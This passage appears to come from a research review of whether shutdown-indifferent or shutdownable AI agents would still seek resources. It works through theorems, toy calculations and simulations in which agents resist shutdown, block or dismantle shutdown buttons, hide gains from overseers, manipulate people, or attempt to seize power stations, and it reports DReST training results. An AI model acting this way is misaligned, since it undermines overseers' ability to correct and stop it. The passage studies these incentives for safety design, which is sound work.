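| Above 1 | Changes the 0 to a 1, using energy from the other region | 1 + 3w |

Here Δ is 3w, so Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent takes something whenever 3 > 1 + 3w, that is, whenever w < 2/3. The agent actually takes something for any w below 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

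The agent never leaves the people's region alone. If the people wanted their middle bit to stay at 0, they don't get that at any value of w in the table. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see this as the main lesson. Thorstad objects that human designers would presumably choose the weights, and could easily give their own region a large one. In the example, a large weight would stop the agent from taking the people's resources, but the agent would still rearrange their region.

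Shutdown plays no part in these theorems. Every strategy has to end with an action called HALT, but the agent decides when to take it, and nobody else can force it to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model is awkward for studying self-preservation. One could add states in which the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect, but they call this kind of solution somewhat ad hoc, and their theorems don't use it.

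The theorems therefore apply to a shutdown-indifferent agent with very little adjustment. Its baseline utility has to be a sum over regions, and the conditioned environment has to be deterministic, as the model requires. The theorems apply to one goal at a time, so there is no need to count goals or check for copies. This makes them better evidence that an indifferent agent would acquire resources than Turner and colleagues' results are.

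But the model avoids the three problems above mostly by assumption. The agent can take as many steps as it likes and only the final state matters, so detours carry no penalty. It can always leave resources unallocated, so having them is never a disadvantage. Each region responds to its actions in a fixed way, which leaves little room for opponents who retaliate unpredictably. The remaining claim is that an agent will take resources that are easy to get and useful to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

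### Agents with random goals

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random, and gets a result less favourable to the prediction that it would acquire resources. Gallow assumes that every possible way for the world to turn out has the same expected desirability, that an outcome's desirability is as likely to be above this average as below it by any given amount, and that how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is acquiring a large amount of resources.

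The odds change when the agent has more choices to make later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes, it waits on the first day unless it likes the first prize best, so it has an 80% chance of waiting. This holds whether the agent commits to a plan at the start or reconsiders every day.

The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose the rich branch lets the agent choose among k outcomes and the modest branch among j, and the desirability of every outcome follows the same distribution. The agent then prefers the rich branch with probability k/(k + j). If the rich branch offers a computer with only one use, this probability is at most 1/2. If the computer has two uses and the modest branch offers one outcome, the probability is 2/3, which matches the count of 4 to 2 in the four-outcome example.

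Gallow concludes that random desires produce a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources or surviving. Having more options also has disadvantages. They take longer to consider, and an agent with many more options than its neighbours may face resentment and competition.

A bias towards having more choices can also make an agent reckless. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, the agent is more likely to play, since only playing can lead to further choices. Similarly, an agent might keep betting its money at bad odds rather than bank it and stop.

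These results depend on the desires being random. If a factory's AI system values every additional car, more steel is better for its goal than less, even if steel has only one use. For goals like that, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems are more informative than Gallow's odds. Someone would still have to show that designers or training are likely to produce such goals.

### Can we rank options by power?

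In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a more general link between resources and power. He describes a situation by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent could bring about in it. An all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, might expand this set in every direction. If so, every agent that maximises expected utility and has any preferences at all will want it.

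For example, suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more computing power, it could raise the 50% to 70%, leaving 15% for each of the others. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the computing power raises the agent's expected utility from 6.25 to 7.75. With these values, the agent would accept up to a 19% risk of ending up with the worst outcome to get the computing power. Expected utility also rises for any other values that aren't all equal.

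This is a stronger conclusion than "most goals", and it doesn't involve shutdown, so it carries over to the conditioned environment. But Tarsney warns that assuming a resource helps with every possible end is quite an idealisation. Real choices nearly always involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power.

Tarsney proves this with two options. When there are four outcomes, one option acts like a shield, letting the agent rule out any one outcome and leaving the other three equally likely. The other acts like a tool, letting the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

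| Agent's goal | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the shield, and one that is hard to please prefers the tool. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose, so no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In the example of the agent that could seize its rival's territory, the majority's choice also depended on the kind of goal.

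The ranking becomes useful again near the top. An agent with *absolute power* could bring about any outcome for certain, so no expected utility maximiser would prefer a different situation. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome has a utility of 10 and its worst has a utility of 0, and it could gain the power to bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 95%. It would accept about a one-in-three risk of the worst outcome to get that power if its expected utility were otherwise 6.25, but only about a 1% risk if it were otherwise 9.4.

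So Tarsney's results are most worrying when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power and poor prospects without it. In a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check, the results may be little help in predicting what any of them will do.

### Acquiring some resources or disempowering people

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Gallow also questions whether getting rid of people would keep an agent's options open, since a future without other decision-makers might give it fewer choices.

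Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the strongest argument that an agent wouldn't stop at a modest amount of resources. In their model, an agent trades with people only while trade gets it more than force would. Having more resources elsewhere doesn't protect people much either. An agent that could mine the asteroids would still gain from stripping the Earth as long as the energy it got was worth the resources it used. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things.

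However, the agent has a reason to take all these resources only if its goal can use them. Suppose that the other region in the Bit Universe starts with the bits 0, 1, 1 instead of 0, 0, 0, and that the agent is indifferent to the people's region. The agent then needs only one unit of energy to reach the highest possible utility, so it has a reason to burn one of the people's three bits. It would gain nothing by burning the other two, although by Theorem 1 it would lose nothing either.

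## Does indifference weaken or strengthen the incentive to acquire resources?

Indifference does both. By Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues, a shutdown-indifferent agent ranks its actions by the baseline utility it expects if nobody presses the button. If that expected utility is v for some action, and q is the chance of a press after the action, then the action is worth v to the indifferent agent. It is worth (1 − q) × v to an ordinary agent that has the same baseline utility and for which shutting down is worth 0.

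Acquiring resources can change q as well as v. Guards and backup servers lower the chance of a press, while buying up every computer in the country probably raises it. The indifferent agent ignores q, so it has less reason to pay for protection and also less reason to avoid alarming people. (The numbers below are invented, except where they come from a named simulation.)

### Paying for protection

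Suppose an agent expects a baseline utility of 6 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It could acquire enough protection to bring that chance down to practically zero, but doing so would reduce its utility by 1. The ordinary agent expects 5 with protection and 3 without it, so it acquires the protection. It would give up as much as 3 to do so. The indifferent agent compares 5 with protection to 6 without it, so it doesn't acquire the protection.

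Holtman found the same difference in the simulated car factory, where an agent can lobby for a later press. The ordinary agent lobbied at every level of lobbying power in the comparison, and the indifferent agent never did. How much the ordinary agent lobbied was a poor guide to how well the button worked, though. With middling lobbying power, it lobbied in almost every period before the press, but with the most power, it lobbied only about once every five periods and people never pressed the button. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) reports similar results when people could use an input terminal to replace the agent's reward function.

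Most resources are useful for more than protection. Suppose the agent could buy a data centre that costs 1, adds 0.5 to its output, and makes the agent harder to shut down, reducing the chance of a press from 50% to 20%. The ordinary agent buys it, since 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 is more than 0.5 × 6 = 3. The indifferent agent doesn't buy it, since 5.5 is less than 6. But if the data centre added 1.5 to output, both agents would buy it. Indifference therefore rules out only purchases that wouldn't be worthwhile without the protection. Money and computing power have so many other uses that indifference may not rule out much.

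### Losing the deterrent

Now suppose the agent can acquire many resources, which is worth 6 if nobody presses the button, or stay modest, which is worth 5. People press the button 60% of the time if it acquires the resources and 10% of the time if it stays modest. The ordinary agent compares 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and stays modest. The indifferent agent compares 6 with 5 and acquires the resources. The ordinary agent would acquire the resources only if they were worth more than 11.25, while the indifferent agent would acquire them if they were worth more than 5.

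Thorstad describes a bad argument for not paying taxes that has the same structure. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad uses it against a different design, which trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, but it also applies to the indifferent agent. Unlike the person who doesn't pay taxes, though, the indifferent agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, because the compensation makes up for whatever it loses in a press, so it loses nothing by making a press more likely.

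An indifferent agent still shuts down if people press the button, but the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it from acquiring resources. In the example, it has a 40% chance of keeping its new resources, and in the other 60% of cases it may do some damage before people press the button. Neither problem arises with the ordinary agent, because it never tries to acquire the resources.

### An agent that can acquire resources and protect itself

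This comparison makes the ordinary agent look better than it should, because it assumes the agent can't interfere with the button. Suppose the agent can also block the button almost completely by giving up 1 unit.

| Plan | Value without a press | Chance of a press | Value to an ordinary agent | Value to an indifferent agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay modest | 5 | 10% | 4.5 | 5 |
| Stay modest and block the button | 4 | about 0 | about 4 | 4 |
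| Acquire resources | 6 | 60% | 2.4 | 6 |
| Acquire resources and block the button | 5 | about 0 | about 5 | 5 |

Both agents now acquire the resources, but the ordinary agent also blocks the shutdown button. The prospect of a button press deters it from acquiring the resources only if blocking the button lowers its utility by more than 1.5.

The overall effect of indifference depends on how easily the agent could resist shutdown. If resistance is difficult, the threat of shutdown would have deterred an ordinary agent from acquiring resources, so making it indifferent leads to more acquisition. If resistance is easy, an ordinary agent would have acquired the resources anyway, along with whatever it needed to protect them, so indifference leads to less acquisition and leaves the shutdown button working. The threat of shutdown is least reliable as a deterrent for very capable agents, which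 are the ones that Soares and colleagues were worried about.

These results also depend on the assumption that shutdown is worth 0. In the first example, the ordinary agent stops protecting itself if shutdown is worth more than 4. In the second, it stops being modest if shutdown is worth more than 4.2. An agent that loses little when the button is pressed has little reason to resist, but the threat of a press won't restrain it much either.

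### Longer plans

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, but could give up its income for 20 steps to double it from then on. Its discount factor is 0.99, and at every step there is a 10% chance that the shutdown button is pressed, whatever the agent does. An ordinary agent multiplies future income by 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for each step of delay, while an indifferent agent applies only the discount factor of 0.99.

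| | Value of 1 after 20 steps | Carry on as before | Invest for 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 0.10 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Indifferent agent | 0.82 | 100 | 164 |

The indifferent agent invests, even though there is an 88% chance that people will shut it down before it earns anything. It would wait up to 68 steps to double its income, while the ordinary agent would wait at most 6.

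This calculation holds for any fixed value of shutdown, not just 0, because a press is equally likely at each step under both plans, so shutdown adds the same amount to each. But it requires the designers to renew the compensation at every step, since investing changes the agent's prospects.

The longer horizon also makes several of the power-seeking theorems fit better, because they apply most clearly to patient agents. A constant, unavoidable risk of shutdown makes an ordinary agent act as if it were impatient, but it doesn't make an indifferent agent any less patient.

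Holtman simulated an extreme case in which people always press the button after the sixth period and the agent can predict this perfectly. In one set of runs, the agent could give up a period's output to double its capacity for making petrol cars, which it had to stop making after the press. The indifferent agent invested whenever it had the chance before the press, even in the sixth period, though it would never use the equipment it added then.

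In another set of runs, the agent could increase its production rate for electric cars, which it would make after the press. It turned down an increase from 10 cars per period to 15 or 20, but accepted one to 25, because at that rate electric cars were worth more than petrol cars even before the press. Indifference therefore also affects which resources an agent seeks, leading it to invest too much in what its baseline goal needs and too little in what it will need after a press.

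### Arranging a press after bad news

So far, the chance that the shutdown button is pressed has depended only on the agent's action. If it also depends on luck, the agent can gain by changing when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but the agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so building the arm is worth 10.

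The same trick makes terrible gambles attractive. Suppose an agent can keep resources worth 9, or stake them all on a 1% chance of 10. If it can arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever it loses, it values the gamble at 10 and takes it. In 99% of cases, it ends up with nothing and shuts down. Such an agent wants more resources but might not keep them for long. Soares and colleagues warn that if it can't press the button itself, it might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people press it.

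The agent also has a reason to prevent button presses that follow good news. Suppose it can drill for ore, with a 50% chance of finding a deposit worth 10 and a 50% chance of finding nothing. People are nervous about an agent with that much ore, so they press the button 90% of the time after a find and 10% of the time otherwise. If nobody has pressed the button, there is only a 10% chance that the agent found ore, so drilling is worth 1. Hiding its finds would reduce the agent's payoff by 1 and lower the chance of a press after a find to 10%. Drilling would then be worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent chooses to hide its finds.

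This is a serious exception to the result that an indifferent agent won't give anything up for protection, since people overseeing an agent would naturally watch for sudden gains. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent would have an incentive to change the programmers so that they don't react this way. The deterrent also returns, because an agent that couldn't hide its finds would prefer any safe job worth more than 1 to drilling. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem but leave the details to future work.

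### Machines that keep running

An agent that acquires mines and factories will probably write software to run them, or build other agents to do it. Soares and colleagues' Theorem 6 shows that the agent won't sacrifice any progress on its baseline goal to make these systems obey a shutdown command. It prefers an action that is even slightly better for the baseline goal, no matter how much worse that action is according to the shutdown utility.

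For example, suppose that adding a stop command to construction machinery would lower the agent's baseline utility from 8 to 7.99. To encourage the agent to add it, the designers set the shutdown utility at −1,000,000 if the machinery keeps running after someone presses the shutdown button and 0 if it stops. Without the stop command, the agent receives compensation of 8 + 1,000,000 after a press, for a total of 8. With the command, it receives 7.99, for a total of 7.99, so it does better by leaving the command out.

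Designers who tried to discourage hoarding in the same way would have the same problem. They might subtract 100 from the shutdown utility for any resources the agent still controls when it shuts down. Once the shutdown button was pressed, the agent would try to give the resources up. But the penalty wouldn't stop it from acquiring them beforehand, because the compensation would rise to cancel whatever the agent expected to lose. And if the agent had handed the resources to systems without a stop command, it might no longer be able to give them up.

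In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent could build a second petrol-car line with or without a stop function, at the same cost. The ordinary agent included the stop function because petrol cars had a negative reward after the button was pressed, while the indifferent agent had no preference. Even when the indifferent agent built a line that could be stopped, it sent the stop signal only after the button was pressed. The signal took one period to arrive, so the line made ten more petrol cars, with a total reward of −20. The ordinary agent avoided this loss by sending the signal one period earlier.

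Holtman fixed this by instead putting a large penalty in the baseline reward for situations where the agent could not do reasonably well after a press. This worked in the simulation because the agent maximises the baseline reward before a press. Holtman also tried reducing the compensation to 90% of its full value, which gave the agent a stake in what happens after a press. The agent then built the line with the stop function, but in two periods it also lobbied for a later press.

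Agents may have their own reasons to keep other systems under control. Holtman expects that an advanced agent would usually be unsure what it will need later, so it would prefer subagents that it can stop and redirect. This seems plausible for a factory that might have to switch products, but it is less reassuring for something like a mine, where the agent may be confident that it will always want more of the output.

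### Taking the button apart for its materials

Suppose people press the shutdown button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and the agent's baseline goal is to make paperclips. The agent might melt down the arm for its metal. Nobody could then press the button, even though the agent wasn't trying to avoid shutdown. Carey makes a similar point, that an AI system might find a way to reuse the physical or computational resources of its shutdown button.

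A very small margin can decide what the agent does, as with the wiring that takes up useful space. Holtman gave the indifferent agent a chance to press or disable its button, where either action would also change that period's car production. The agent did neither when acting would lower production by 1%, but when acting would raise it by 1%, the agent did one or the other, with no preference between them.

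This problem gets worse as an agent becomes able to use more kinds of resources. An agent that can use only steel may have no reason to take a plastic button, but one that can use any kind of matter has a reason to take everything within reach. An ordinary agent would also take the button apart, even if doing so used more resources than it gained.

The small margin also makes the problem easier to fix for an indifferent agent. Designers only need to ensure that disabling the button takes slightly more resources than its parts would provide. Holtman suggests having the agent's own software check for a regular "permission" message from a control centre, signed with a secret key. If the messages stop, the software treats that as a button press. An agent that dismantled the transmitter would therefore shut itself down. To keep running, it would have to steal the key or break the encryption, and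 an indifferent agent has no reason to spend resources on that.

### Obedience without good oversight

The safety result that Carey and Everitt prove for indifferent agents, Proposition 16, depends on four conditions. With a suitable penalty for failing to shut down, the agent obeys the shutdown instructions it actually receives and leaves its overseer able to give the right ones, provided that:

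1. Whenever the agent acts in the best way for its baseline goal, assuming no shutdown instruction, the overseer remains *vigilant*. This means that the overseer asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.
2. After acting in this way, the agent can still shut down completely, along with any subagents.
3. A press and no press are both always possible, as the compensation already requires.
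4. Shutting down never harms people on balance.

Acquiring resources could easily undermine three of these conditions. An agent that buys up newspapers may leave its overseers poorly informed, and one that builds machines without a stop command may be unable to shut down completely. The fourth condition fails if the agent takes over the electricity supply and people can no longer manage without the agent. An indifferent agent wouldn't take over the supply to make itself indispensable, since that would only protect it from having its shutdown button pressed. But it might do so because electricity is useful, and people would be just as dependent on the agent.

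Carey and Everitt also give an example in which the agent obeys every instruction and still does harm. A person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to keep running. If the agent leaves the person alone, the person asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. If the agent manipulates the person, they may fail to ask. Manipulation gives the agent slightly more baseline reward, so the indifferent agent manipulates the person and then does whatever they say. The person's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had simply shut down.

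The agent manipulates the person to get the extra reward, not to avoid shutdown. It would do the same if manipulation made a shutdown request more likely, as long as it still got that reward. Indifference therefore does nothing to discourage the agent from acquiring influence over people when that influence helps it achieve its baseline goal.

### Is human control a cost to every goal?

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI agent hinders almost any goal the agent might have. If the agent would achieve X without interference, people override it with probability q, and an override reduces what it achieves by L, then it can expect to achieve X − qL. The agent therefore does better when q is lower.

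The claim has important exceptions. Clark excludes goals that can't be achieved without human welfare, although a separate argument concludes that even agents with these goals may have a reason to weaken human control. The claim also requires the agent to believe that overrides never correct its mistakes, because an agent that expected people to catch its errors might want to keep them in charge.

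Utility indifference stops this loss from affecting the agent's choices. Pressing the shutdown button still means fewer paperclips, which is a loss under the baseline goal, but the agent maximises its compensated utility, for which L is effectively zero. Clark doesn't treat this as a solution, and cites Soares and colleagues as evidence that nobody yet knows how to build an agent that is reliably indifferent to correction.

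Clark compares four ways an agent could respond to human control. It could accept that control, become indispensable, influence people, or remove their control by force. An agent that is indifferent to being overridden gains nothing by making an override less likely. But Clark also gives two deterrents to force. A failed attempt would probably provoke an override, and a successful one could leave the agent without the power, hardware and maintenance that people supply. Indifference removes the first deterrent. The second weakens as agents become more self-sufficient, and an agent might eventually gain resources by removing people's control.

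Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if it cooperates and nobody presses its shutdown button. An ordinary agent values cooperation at 9.5, because it allows for the risk of a press. The agent could instead try to seize the power stations, which lowers its payoff by 0.2. Half the time it succeeds and gains 12. Otherwise, people press the button at once and it gains nothing. The ordinary agent values the attempt at 0.5 × 12 − 0.2 = 5.8, so it cooperates. The indifferent agent considers only the cases where nobody presses the button. In those cases the attempt has succeeded, so it values the attempt at 12 − 0.2 = 11.8 and chooses it over cooperating, which it values at 10.

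This depends on people responding to a failed attempt by pressing the button. Suppose half of the failures lead to a press, and after the other half people cut the agent off from the power grid instead, which also leaves it with nothing. If nobody presses the button, the attempt has only a two-in-three chance of having succeeded, so it is worth 8 − 0.2 = 7.8. The indifferent agent then prefers to cooperate. People can still deter it with measures that the compensation doesn't cover.

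## Do other designs that accept shutdown change the answer?

Researchers have proposed several other ways to make an agent accept shutdown. Most give the agent no reason to protect itself from shutdown but leave it with other reasons to acquire resources. The main exceptions change the agent's final goals or penalise it directly for gaining influence.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Suppose a robot can do a job indoors for a reward of 6, or go out to a yard and load a lorry for a reward of 10. Half the times it goes out, people steer it back inside before it can load anything, and it earns nothing.

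Armstrong and O'Rourke explain how Orseau and Armstrong dealt with this problem in 2016, in work on "safely interruptible" agents. They looked at two standard learning algorithms, which both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step from s to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: R(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q of any action in s′)

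Sarsa: R(s, a) + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

With γ close to 1, Sarsa learns that going to the yard is worth about 5, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning learns that it is worth about 10, because loading the lorry is still the best action in the yard, however often people prevent it. Q-learning therefore needs no correction. The correction for Sarsa adds back the difference in Q between the action the agent would have taken and the one people made it take. Here the difference is 10 − 0, which makes up for the lost load.

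This alters the assumption about known dynamics. The robot's estimates describe an environment where nobody interrupts it, so the power-seeking theorems apply to that environment. If people wanted to keep the robot away from valuable equipment in the yard, steering it back inside wouldn't teach it to stay away.

The method only covers interruptions that replace one action with another. If people cut the power instead, and the robot's rewards end there, ordinary Q-learning lowers the estimated value of whatever action led to the shutdown.

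### Indifference to other events

Armstrong and O'Rourke show that designers can make an agent indifferent to events other than shutdown. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door and later sells drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Staff check the ages of 1% of people, and the robot loses 1 if they catch it making a mistake. Half the crowd is under 18. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because that earns it 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

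The robot hands out the extra wristbands only because they lead to sales later. One solution is to apply a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar, cancelling whatever it expects to earn from drinks. The robot then cares only about judging ages correctly while it is at the door. Another solution is to count drink sales only for the 1% of people whose ages the staff check, since the robot can't influence who they are.

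Indifference can remove a reason to acquire something, but designers have to identify the goal or event involved. A correction for shutdown doesn't change how useful steel or computers are for pursuing the agent's baseline goal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke define rewards over whole histories, so both solutions give up the assumption that reward depends only on the current state. They also point out that the correction at the bar is unstable, because an agent would expect to gain and lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the later goal, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep the correction.

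### An agent that protects its own goal

Holtman addresses this instability by putting the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or somebody else can change it. The agent judges any change by its current reward function, so it avoids changes that would make it act differently later. Holtman proves that the agent also avoids such changes to the part that takes over after a button press, as long as a press is possible.

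This gives the agent a reason, possibly a strong one, to protect its reward function, even though it gains nothing by locking its off switch. In one simulation, a visitor offers the car factory's agent some free petrol cars if it will delete its compensation term. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying to delay the button press. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent turns down 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But Holtman warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent will divert a lot of resources to protecting its reward function, including from threats such as giant meteorites.

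Holtman also calculates the compensation differently. Soares and colleagues use the average baseline value over all the cases in which nobody presses the button. Holtman uses the baseline value from the exact situation the agent is in when somebody presses it:

compensation = (value of carrying on with the baseline goal from here) − (value of pursuing the shutdown goal from here)

This removes the agent's reason to arrange a press after bad news, because the compensation then reflects the bad news too. Holtman simulated a gamble that would either double a period's production or reduce it to zero, with a press after every loss. An agent with the older formula took the gamble at every chance of winning from 30% to 70%. Holtman's agent refused at 30% and 40%, was indifferent at 50%, and accepted at 60% and 70%.

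The new formula also removes the reason to hide good news. In the earlier drilling example, drilling openly is now worth 5 and hiding the ore is worth 4.

For the theorems, this replaces the conditioned environment with one in which pressing the button doesn't change the agent's goal. Whether one set of options contains a copy of another no longer depends on when people tend to press the button, which makes the condition easier to check. But the threat of a press still doesn't deter the agent. Suppose the agent that could try to seize the power stations could go back to cooperating after a failed attempt, for a payoff of 10, if nobody pressed the button. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 = 10.8, more than the 10 the agent gets from cooperating all along.

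Holtman found that the compensation formula creates one odd new incentive. The formula subtracts what an agent with the shutdown goal could achieve, so the real agent gains by building a device that would sabotage such an agent. The sabotaged agent exists only in the calculation, so the device raises the compensation without ever doing anything in the real world. Holtman's simulated agent built the device when it could, and Holtman then designed a second version of the formula to remove the incentive.

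*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) turns this approach into a general method. The agent learns one model of the world from observation but plans with another, which designers edit so that chosen parts of the world don't affect its decisions. Designers can always achieve this by deleting every reward from the planning model, but then the agent has no reason to do its job. Designers who wanted an agent to be indifferent to owning more computers would face the same trade-off, because the agent may need some computers for its work.

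### Two levels of compensation

Carey compares two ways to set an agent's reward for shutting down. Suppose an agent can work in an office with a shutdown button, where it expects a reward of 8, or in a workshop with no button, where it expects 8.1. (The numbers are invented.) If the reward for shutting down equals what the agent would otherwise have received in the office, it gets 8 there whether or not it is shut down, so it goes to the workshop.

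If the agent instead gets the same reward for shutting down as it could have got by avoiding the button altogether, that reward is 8.1. Shutting down is then exactly as good as the best alternative, so the agent could pick either. Designers could let a person break the tie, but the agent would then defer to that person wherever it could shut down, and Carey thinks this would undermine the reason for giving it autonomy.

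Neither answer makes resources less useful to the agent. The "best alternative" to shutting down could be buying every computer in the country. A person who breaks ties could stop the purchase, but only by supervising the agent at every step.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's approach changes the agent's preferences more radically. It starts from the earlier theorem that an agent with a preference between its prospects with and without a press will reliably try to prevent or cause one. As Thorstad sets it out, the theorem assumes that:

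- the agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available;
- they are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better prospect;
- it doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects it values equally;
- it plans by working backwards from its later choices;
- it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what results.

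Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that this theorem and others like it also require *complete* preferences. This means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley proposes to train agents without complete preferences. They should satisfy a condition called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down:

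1. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.
2. It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.

"No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random, which is different from utility indifference. Suppose the agent prefers one short trajectory, S1, to another, S2, and has no preference between either of them and a long trajectory, L. If it valued L the same as both S1 and S2, it would have to value S1 and S2 the same, which it doesn't. So no single utility function can describe its preferences.

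The theorems about shutdown avoidance need such a function because their proofs swap the values of shutting down and continuing. No such swap can make a POST agent prefer one trajectory length to another, so the theorems apply only to its choices between trajectories of the same length.

Agents rarely know how long they will run, though. Cullen and colleagues report Thornley's proof that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called *Neutrality+*. If two options X and Y could both lead to the same set of lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

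Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over every possible length l,

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent shuts down after length l. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It won't pay for guards or backup servers whose only use is to keep it running.

But it may still pay for a machine. Take the earlier robot that can do a job worth 5 today or a larger job next week, with a 99% chance of a press tomorrow. The small job counts for 5 whether the robot runs for a day or a fortnight, so its total is 10. If the larger job is worth 8, waiting has a total of 0 + 8 = 8, and the robot does the small job. The shutdown-indifferent robot would wait. But if the robot could spend today buying a machine that made next week's job worth 12, it would buy the machine. An ordinary agent would do so only if next week's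 job were worth more than 500. (Giving the two lengths unequal weights would change these thresholds.)

The majority for the resource-rich region also holds. Suppose that, for every length, the modest region leads to M and the rich region lets the agent choose between R1 and R2. The earlier swaps then give the same two-to-one majority, as long as they apply to all lengths at once.

The result changes only if the resources determine how long the agent runs before shutdown. If the rich region always leads to a later shutdown than the modest one, a POST agent picks between them at random, no matter how much the resources are worth.

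### How to train such an agent

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduce a reward for this purpose, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same small grid of squares many times, collecting coins. In each grid, it can press a button that delays its shutdown. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

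λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length.

In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. Dividing by m makes both coins worth 1, ignoring discounting within a run. With λ = 0.9, the agent earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the first run's length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that chose the same length 32 times in a row would earn 0.20 in the last run. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

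Two measures, again written as sums over every length l, show how close an agent comes to this:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents on a single grid, while Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Agents with the DReST reward scored about 0.75 on Neutrality when trained with PPO and about 0.77 with A2C, two standard training algorithms. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents scored 0.74 on Usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for agents with the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice may have kept the DReST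 agents from learning the training grids too closely.

In October 2026, an update to *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced the paper's language-model results, which had partly depended on the order of the answer options. The new experiments used four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. After DReST training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality and at least 0.99 on Usefulness. Before training, none had scored above 0.24 on Neutrality.

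The update also tested whether the models would make sacrifices to influence when they shut down. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of shutting down early and scoring 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late and scoring 9. It can write a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25% but lowers both scores by 2. This raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should refuse. Compared with ordinary training, DReST training reduced the share of answers that made such sacrifices by 5 to 20 percentage points. In a follow-up test where there was little to gain, it reduced the share by 17 to 27 points.

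These tests cover spending on protection, but not resource acquisition in general, because the coins in the grids are rewards in themselves rather than means to other rewards. A test of acquisition would need something like a key that gives no reward itself and is useful only for opening doors.

### What neutrality costs

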